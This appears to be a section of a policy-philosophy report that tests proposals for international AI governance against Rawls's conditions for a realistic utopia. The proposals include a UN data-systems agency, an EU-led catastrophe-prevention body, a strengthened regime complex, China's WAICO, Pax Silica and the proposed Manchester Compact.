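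MacAskill describes that aim by borrowing Rawls's idea of primary goods, though he does not use *The Law of Peoples*. He explains primary goods as things rational people want whatever else they want, and his "societal primary goods" are things a society would benefit from whatever future its members hope for. These include material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society choose well, such as open options, good collective deliberation and enough stability to protect these arrangements.

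| Feature | Rawls's realistic utopia | MacAskill's viatopia |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A just order among peoples | A society well placed to reach a near-best future |
| Place in time | A lasting condition | A stage on the way to something else |
| Standard of success | Institutions meet principles of justice | The expected value of the future is high enough |
| Meaning of "feasible" | Human beings could achieve it under some historical conditions | An informed observer today gives it enough probability |
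| Disagreement about values | Permanent among reasonable people | A reason to keep options open and go on deliberating |
| Wealth | Enough to support just or decent institutions | Abundance, as a societal primary good |

MacAskill defines viatopia more exactly in the notes to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the Forethought newsletter version. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". He defines a best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer.

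Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of a future worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it meets MacAskill's numerical definition. A society certain to have a future worth 45 does not. Yet MacAskill would hardly welcome the first society, since he wants very low catastrophic risk. He offers another definition for people who do not think value can be measured on such a scale. The first society would not meet it, because that definition requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

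The percentile also makes feasibility a matter of probability. If the observer thinks there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that things will go as well as they would under some excellent world order, that order is better than the best feasible outcome. Estlund would object that people may be able to do something they will almost certainly not do. Rawls's standard allows for such an order, but it is much less useful to someone choosing between risky policies this year.

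MacAskill's list is also less neutral than he intends. The country in Rawls's example that prefers a pastoral and leisurely life may have little use for abundance or advanced technology. MacAskill calls the list provisional, and he could reply that both would still help the country survive and keep other choices open. But people who want a simple life may see some of those choices as a threat to it.

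### Legitimacy and democracy

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal concentrate on who may make rules for AI, a question that neither a high expected value nor a just distribution settles. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they observe that much regulation of AI consists of non-binding ethics guidelines from transnational bodies. They assume that global governance should be at least minimally democratic and fair, and set out what a theory of such governance has to cover. In their view, fairness includes the distribution of AI's benefits and burdens as well as how particular systems treat individuals.

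In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), Erman and Furendal argue that good results alone do not make AI governance legitimate. People must also make the decisions through suitable procedures, including a democratic minimum. They distinguish governance *of* AI, in which people make rules for the technology, from governance *by* AI, in which AI systems make or carry out decisions. They conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks properties it needs for legitimacy, and that handing certain decisions to AI systems would reduce legitimacy further.

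Their standard is stricter than Rawls's in one respect. He accepts decent peoples that consult their members but are not democracies, and he asks only that peoples be equal parties to the agreements that bind them. A treaty between governments could satisfy him without giving the people it affects any democratic control. Both he and they would be troubled by the situation Sahebi and Formosa describe, in which the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China in practice write digital rules that bind countries with little or no say in them.

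Erman's view of feasibility helps to explain why she and Furendal can demand democracy where little exists. *Global democracy and feasibility*, which she co-wrote, makes the test of feasibility depend on a principle's purpose and on when it should take effect. By that test, governments' present reluctance would count heavily against a plan to create a world parliament for AI next year, but it does not rule out a democratic minimum as a standard for judging institutions. The standard can therefore identify an illegitimate body without providing a feasible replacement, and officials may have to decide whether an effective but undemocratic body is better than none. That decision requires both empirical and normative work, and *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda to which Erman and Furendal contributed, calls for both.

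### The nirvana objection

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) criticises a different mistake, that of comparing existing institutions with a perfect alternative. The economist Harold Demsetz criticised policy-makers for this "nirvana approach" in 1969 and wanted them to compare real institutions with one another. He described three fallacies that the paper applies to AI policy. The first is assuming that a replacement will work better without examining its faults. The second is ignoring the costs of regulation. The third is assuming that people could be different from how they are, and so comparing a world with AI risks to a world with no risks at all.

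Suppose an AI hiring tool wrongly rejects eight in every hundred good applicants, while human recruiters wrongly reject twelve. A regulator who bans the tool because it makes mistakes is comparing it with a flawless recruiter. If the human recruiters take over again, more good applicants will be rejected. The tool's imperfection alone is therefore not a sound reason for a ban, though the regulator may have others, for example if the tool's errors all fall on one group.

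Rawls avoids part of this objection because he takes "men as they are", which rules out institutions that depend on exceptionally virtuous people, and because he expects some states to break the rules. The objection applies more strongly to his prediction that peoples will learn to keep rules for moral reasons, since this relies on people whose conduct has already changed. He calls the prediction a conjecture, and the growth of religious toleration gives it some support.

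The objection has more force against the way someone might use his ideal. A Society of Peoples may be feasible in some future century without being an option for negotiators today. If they reject a modest AI agreement because it falls short of that order, they make Demsetz's mistake, even though the order is feasible in Rawls's sense. They avoid the mistake if they compare the agreement with their other options and consider whether it would make a better agreement easier or harder to reach. *Justice After Identity* repeats Sen's version of the complaint, that the search for perfect justice can distract people from achievable alternatives. That is a risk of using an ideal badly, and a feasible ideal may increase it, because its supporters can more easily mistake a future possibility for a present option.

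### If AI changes what people can do

Rawls lets institutions vary but holds human nature fixed. AI may make human nature harder to hold fixed by changing what some people can do, or by adding participants that are not human. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses how to evaluate authority under "radical capability asymmetry", where one party is far more capable than another. Ordinary political control requires the parties to be fairly close in ability. Legislators and judges do not need to know as much as the officials they supervise, but they have to understand the officials' reasons well enough to challenge them. The paper cites a 1970 article by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who argued that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If they are right, people will struggle to regulate an AI system whose behaviour they cannot model.

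The stability of a Rawlsian order depends on trust, which requires that peoples can tell who is keeping the rules. An inspector can count warheads but may be unable to tell what an advanced AI system would do in a new situation. Other AI systems might help with inspection and make some agreements feasible that are now impossible to check. But inspectors would need reasons to trust those systems, and a country without good systems of its own might have to rely on a rival's.

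*Artificial Persons* (2026) raises a related problem about AI systems that might count as persons. Rawls thought questions of justice arise under certain circumstances, including roughly equal powers and moderate scarcity. These circumstances might not hold for artificial persons, which could have very different abilities and live on computing power and energy instead of food and shelter. *Artificial Persons* still argues that they could cooperate on fair terms if they had the moral capacities Rawls attributes to citizens. But Rawls's argument from "men as they are" would not show that artificial persons would develop a sense of justice by living under just institutions, because it relies on a claim about human psychology.

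A similar difficulty could arise among human societies. If one state gained far more control of AI than any other, it might no longer need the others' cooperation. It could still have moral reasons to treat them as equals, but they would have less power to hold it to its promises while any habit of trust developed.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, as one of several ways to keep options open. An expiry date would let governments reconsider an agreement once they knew more about AI. But each government would also know when the others might leave. That could undermine Rawls's process of moral learning, which depends on peoples seeing the rules kept over a long period. Governments could reduce this problem by making the duty to renegotiate permanent and letting only the technical limits expire, provided the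 strongest governments still had a reason to renegotiate.

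## Testing international AI institutions against Rawls's conditions

Anyone designing an international body for AI has to decide how much to ask of governments, and Rawls's conditions offer one way to judge the result. The five questions below are this report's own application of those conditions, not Rawls's or that of the writers discussed here.

1. Can existing governments run it, with information that officials can actually get?
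2. Would they keep to it for reasons beyond present advantage? Nobody can observe this in a new body, so the practical test is whether members could see one another keep the rules and come to trust each other.
3. Can liberal and non-liberal states both accept it as free and equal parties?
4. Does it help societies that lack capacity? Rawls's duty of assistance aims at decent self-government, not equal technology. But a government that can't assess an AI system will struggle to protect its people from it.
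5. Is there a permissible path to it from here, and one that is politically possible and likely to work?

Rawls set his conditions for a whole international order, so a single institution does not have to meet all of them. An AI inspectorate could leave aid to a development bank, for example. If no other institution provides the aid, the gap counts against the arrangement as a whole.

### A UN agency with inspectors

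The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger wants the United Nations to set up an International Data-Based Systems Agency. He prefers "data-based systems" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks machines imitate only part of human intelligence and have no moral capacity. In *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of “AI”* (2025), he says the agency would approve products before they went on sale, much as drug regulators do. It would also enforce respect for human rights and help countries cooperate on the technology.

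An earlier article, *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA*, sets out the agency's powers. The agency could permit or forbid research projects, and its inspectors would have access at all times to any relevant place, data or person. If a government or company failed to correct a violation, the agency could call for the system to be disconnected and impose a fine, set as a percentage of the state's annual budget or the company's pre-tax profit.

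Kirchschlaeger calls this realistic because governments have restrained dangerous technologies before. They limited nuclear research and development with the help of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. They also banned chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, despite resistance from industry, and the ozone hole is slowly closing.

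These cases are good evidence that people are capable of such restraint, but weaker evidence that governments could create this agency now. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out that the IAEA began in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Governments agreed at the time that nuclear weapons threatened human existence, and they have no such agreement about AI. Nuclear inspectors can also track scarce materials, while AI lacks the same physical bottleneck. Tracking advanced chips may be a partial substitute, but inspectors could not learn from it whether a program violates anyone's rights.

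Nuclear governance is also a better precedent for monitoring than for market approval or fines, since the IAEA does not license reactors for sale. A fine of 1 per cent on a government that spends $5 trillion a year would be $50 billion, and it is unclear who would collect it.

Kirchschlaeger argues that human rights are a minimum standard and belong to no single culture. But Rawls's list of human rights is shorter, and Kirchschlaeger's agency would also protect privacy and promote the UN's development goals. A non-liberal government might willingly ban apps that sexualise images of children, one of Kirchschlaeger's examples, but still refuse to let foreign inspectors veto its surveillance systems.

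He cites support from Pope Francis, the Dalai Lama, the UN secretary-general António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but none of them can commit a leading AI power to a treaty. The Elders, a group of world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, have suggested that one or more countries begin by asking the UN's International Law Commission, through the General Assembly, to draft a treaty for an AI safety agency. That path is permissible, but the most powerful states could still refuse to join the resulting treaty.

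### A narrow mandate against catastrophe

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Judit Bayer asks governments to agree on much less. She proposes that the European Union start a body whose only task is to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. She leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because governments disagree about them, although later branches could cover such subjects. States, companies, researchers and civil society would share control, and two emergency units could meet within hours of a warning.

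The body would enforce its rules through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers use a model that runs on a company's computers. Companies already set terms for this access and can withdraw it. Bayer proposes adding a central register of the APIs for high-risk models, possibly under a new internet domain, .aiapi. The body could remove violators from the register, revoke their access keys or name them publicly. She expects this to work without a universal treaty or coercion by states.

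Bayer's plan would not reach every dangerous system. She acknowledges that developers could use unregistered APIs, copy registered ones or run systems privately. Downloadable models are a bigger problem for her plan, because nobody can revoke a key to a copy that someone already has. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months. A laboratory could also lose control of a system before offering it to anyone.

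The narrow mandate does well on Rawls's third question. The United States and China don't need a common view of privacy to agree that nobody should deploy a system likely to cause mass deaths. EU leadership may cause more trouble. Bayer thinks the EU has a diplomatic neutrality that Washington and Beijing lack, but Roberts and colleagues note that states have refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions they did not help draft. A charter prepared in Brussels could meet the same objection even if it were short and culturally neutral.

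### Strengthening what already exists

Roberts and colleagues would put most of the effort into existing institutions. These form a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. It includes UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and technical standards bodies. Roberts and colleagues call the complex weak because its institutions seldom coordinate and many of its rules are voluntary. For example, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter then worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools.

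They want these institutions to align their targets, share information and set up ways to resolve conflicts. An expert body would supply common goals. They suggest the OECD as a stopgap. Because some states see it as too European, it would ideally have a mandate from the G20 group of large economies. They call a stronger complex of institutions "the most desirable and realistic path forward".

Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments turned from a central regime towards action at many levels, including by cities and companies, with a UN scientific panel providing shared evidence. Roberts and colleagues accept that AI involves more rivalry between states and sharper conflicts of values, and that governments and companies have broken climate pledges and could do the same with AI.

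Governments already run this system and can improve it in small steps, but its principles are often too vague for anyone to break. For example, every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet Roberts and colleagues observe that the EU applies fairness to facial recognition by banning it, while China, citing social stability, permits technology that recognises ethnicity. If both can claim to be keeping the same promise, neither learns whether the other is trustworthy. Rawls's process of moral learning needs rules precise enough for members to notice a breach.

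Roberts and colleagues also aim only for what current geopolitical conditions allow. In Rawls's terms, they offer a transitional policy, and a reformer who adopts it still needs some idea of where the transition should lead.

### What each proposal gives up

| Question | Kirchschlaeger's UN agency | Bayer's EU-led body | Stronger regime complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can governments run it? | Only with powers they have never given such a body | Partly, since companies control access | Yes |
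| Could members see the rules being kept? | Yes, if inspectors get in | Only for registered systems | Seldom |
| Could liberal and non-liberal states accept it? | Doubtful beyond basic rights | Probably, if they accept the EU's lead | Yes, while the principles stay vague |
| Does it help societies that lack capacity? | Yes, through technical cooperation | Not at first | Somewhat, through expert guidance |
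| Is there a permissible path? | A treaty, which major powers can refuse | A short charter and a voluntary register | Small steps from existing bodies |

Kirchschlaeger's proposal combines broad authority with strong enforcement, so it needs the most consent. Bayer's has some enforcement but covers fewer subjects, while the proposal by Roberts and colleagues covers many subjects with little enforcement. In the earlier treaty example, a modest agreement with inspection left fewer warheads than a stricter one without it. Similarly, a narrow AI agreement that members can check may achieve more than broad principles that they can't check.

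Poorer countries might still object to an agreement that protects everyone from catastrophe but leaves them dependent on foreign technology. Assistance could therefore be one condition of their consent, even if Bayer's mandate would be simpler without it.

### Rival coalitions in 2026

China has made assistance central to its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and membership reached 38 by mid-August.

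WAICO is still being set up. On 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement establishing it and would keep working to bring the organisation into operation (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, in Chinese). WAICO is outside the UN system, although its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its published aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary of the agreement, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions no power to inspect or penalise anyone.

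Governments can run a body with such modest duties, but members may learn little about one another from it. WAICO does better on the fourth question, at least in its intentions. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if all the places went to the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would not give a country an AI industry or the political institutions that Rawls thought assistance should build.

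China bases its wider approach on "digital sovereignty", meaning that each country chooses its own technological path and respects the choices of others. This resembles Rawls's principles of independence and non-intervention. But Rawls denies that independence lets a government treat its own population as it likes, and a non-liberal government could use digital sovereignty to claim that freedom.

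In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Rawls also opposed a world government, but he expected peoples to set up common organisations and follow their rules. Under his view, a country could reject a world regulator for AI, but not every common rule.

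Washington does cooperate with countries it chooses. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals, which had 25 signatories by August 2026. The State Department then drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of a related AI statement that they would lose their place in the coalition if they also joined China's. The draft did not name China or WAICO. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), based on a draft seen by Reuters, named Kazakhstan as the only country known to belong to both. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported on 19 August that the department had not sent the letter.

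Such a coalition is feasible and may be useful to its members. But they joined for secure supplies and access to American technology, so they have little reason to stay if another partner offers better terms. An order built on two such coalitions would be a modus vivendi at best. Pressure to choose a side also makes it harder for countries like Kazakhstan to carry information or compromises between the two.

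### The UN bodies and the Manchester Compact

The UN offers a forum that both sides could use. In August 2025 it created an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and held the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments talk, but neither can make binding rules.

Kirchschlaeger would find the UN panel inadequate because he rejects advisory panels without legal authority. Roberts and colleagues give a reason to value it anyway, as a source of shared expertise. In 2024 they doubted that governments could create such a body. Governments have now done so, but it will help only if they use its advice. The panel could help poorer states without their own experts, and agreed evidence might make later rules precise enough to check. It can't verify what happens inside a laboratory unless governments or companies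 give it the information.

Britain has proposed an agreement that would go further than discussion but stop short of regulation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

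The compact is still a proposal, so its membership and powers are undecided. The G20 includes liberal and non-liberal governments, among them the United States and China, but few poor countries. Disclosure and independent checks would do more for trust than another statement of principles, provided the checkers could see the systems that matter and publish what they found. Those are also the terms that a government worried about losing an advantage is most likely to object to. If negotiators drop them to get every government to sign, the compact will probably resemble the vague G20 principles that Roberts and colleagues criticise.

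### Whether the leading AI powers are peoples

Rawls's third question assumes that the parties are liberal or decent peoples. The United States is a constitutional democracy, and Rawls treats actual democracies, despite their faults, as evidence that peace among liberal peoples is possible. On that reading, it belongs in the Society of Peoples. A stricter reader can object that the United States lacks basic health care for all and has only limited public financing of elections, two of the institutions Rawls thought liberal peoples need.

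China's case depends on whether it counts as a decent people. Rawls requires a decent people to respect basic human rights, consult its members, and let them dissent and receive a serious answer. His consultation hierarchy does not require competitive elections, so a sympathetic reader could compare it with the congresses and advisory bodies that China's government cites when it calls the country a "whole-process people's democracy". In 2022, however, the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected that assessment. If the UN assessment is right, China fails Rawls's test whatever form its consultation takes.

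The United States and China also behave in some ways like the self-interested states that Rawls contrasted with peoples. Roberts and colleagues describe American controls on chip exports and China's policy of moving technology between civilian and military use, and find that each side treats AI as a source of advantage. Rawls would let well-ordered peoples exclude an outlaw state from cooperation, so someone who considers China an outlaw state could defend the export controls on that basis. This defence works only if the controls are meant to protect human rights or prevent aggression, because controls meant to preserve a lead would be ordinary rivalry, even if the target had a terrible record.

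Whether a power is well-ordered doesn't settle whether to negotiate with it. A few powers have most of the capacity to build and regulate AI, and Roberts and colleagues think an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Excluding one of these powers because it is not well-ordered could make such an agreement useless. Negotiators may have to begin with a modus vivendi, as the hostile faiths did in Rawls's account of toleration, and write rules that would let trust develop later, without pretending that every signatory is already a decent people.

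### Companies without a seat

Companies fit Rawls's scheme even less well. The parties to his international agreement represent peoples, and he expects each government to regulate its own economy. But AI companies own many of the leading models and employ many of the people whose expertise an inspector would need. A small country may have no practical way to regulate a foreign company on which its hospitals and ministries depend. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

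The three proposals involve companies in different ways. Kirchschlaeger would put company representatives on an advisory council and subject companies to inspections and fines. Roberts and colleagues want companies to take part because regulators need their knowledge, but warn that companies have strong commercial reasons to weaken the rules. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a body founded by technology companies, civil society groups and academics, after concluding that the partnership was not changing its corporate members' attitudes.

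Bayer goes furthest by giving companies a share in governing. She would limit their influence by letting states veto the basic standards and by barring companies from defining risk categories alone. She also proposes rotating seats, rights of appeal and public audits. These rules would help, but a company that supplies both the technical evidence and the means of enforcement could still have more influence than its formal vote suggests.

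Rawls gives a reason not to treat companies as equal parties to an agreement among peoples. A people has citizens whose interests its government should represent, while a company answers mainly to its owners and can be sold or dissolved. Peoples could instead consult companies and jointly require them to disclose incidents and admit inspectors. Each company's home government would enforce these duties. This would fail if a home government valued its companies' lead in AI more than the agreement, and Rawls blamed monopolistic and oligarchic interests for some of the worst conduct of actual democracies.
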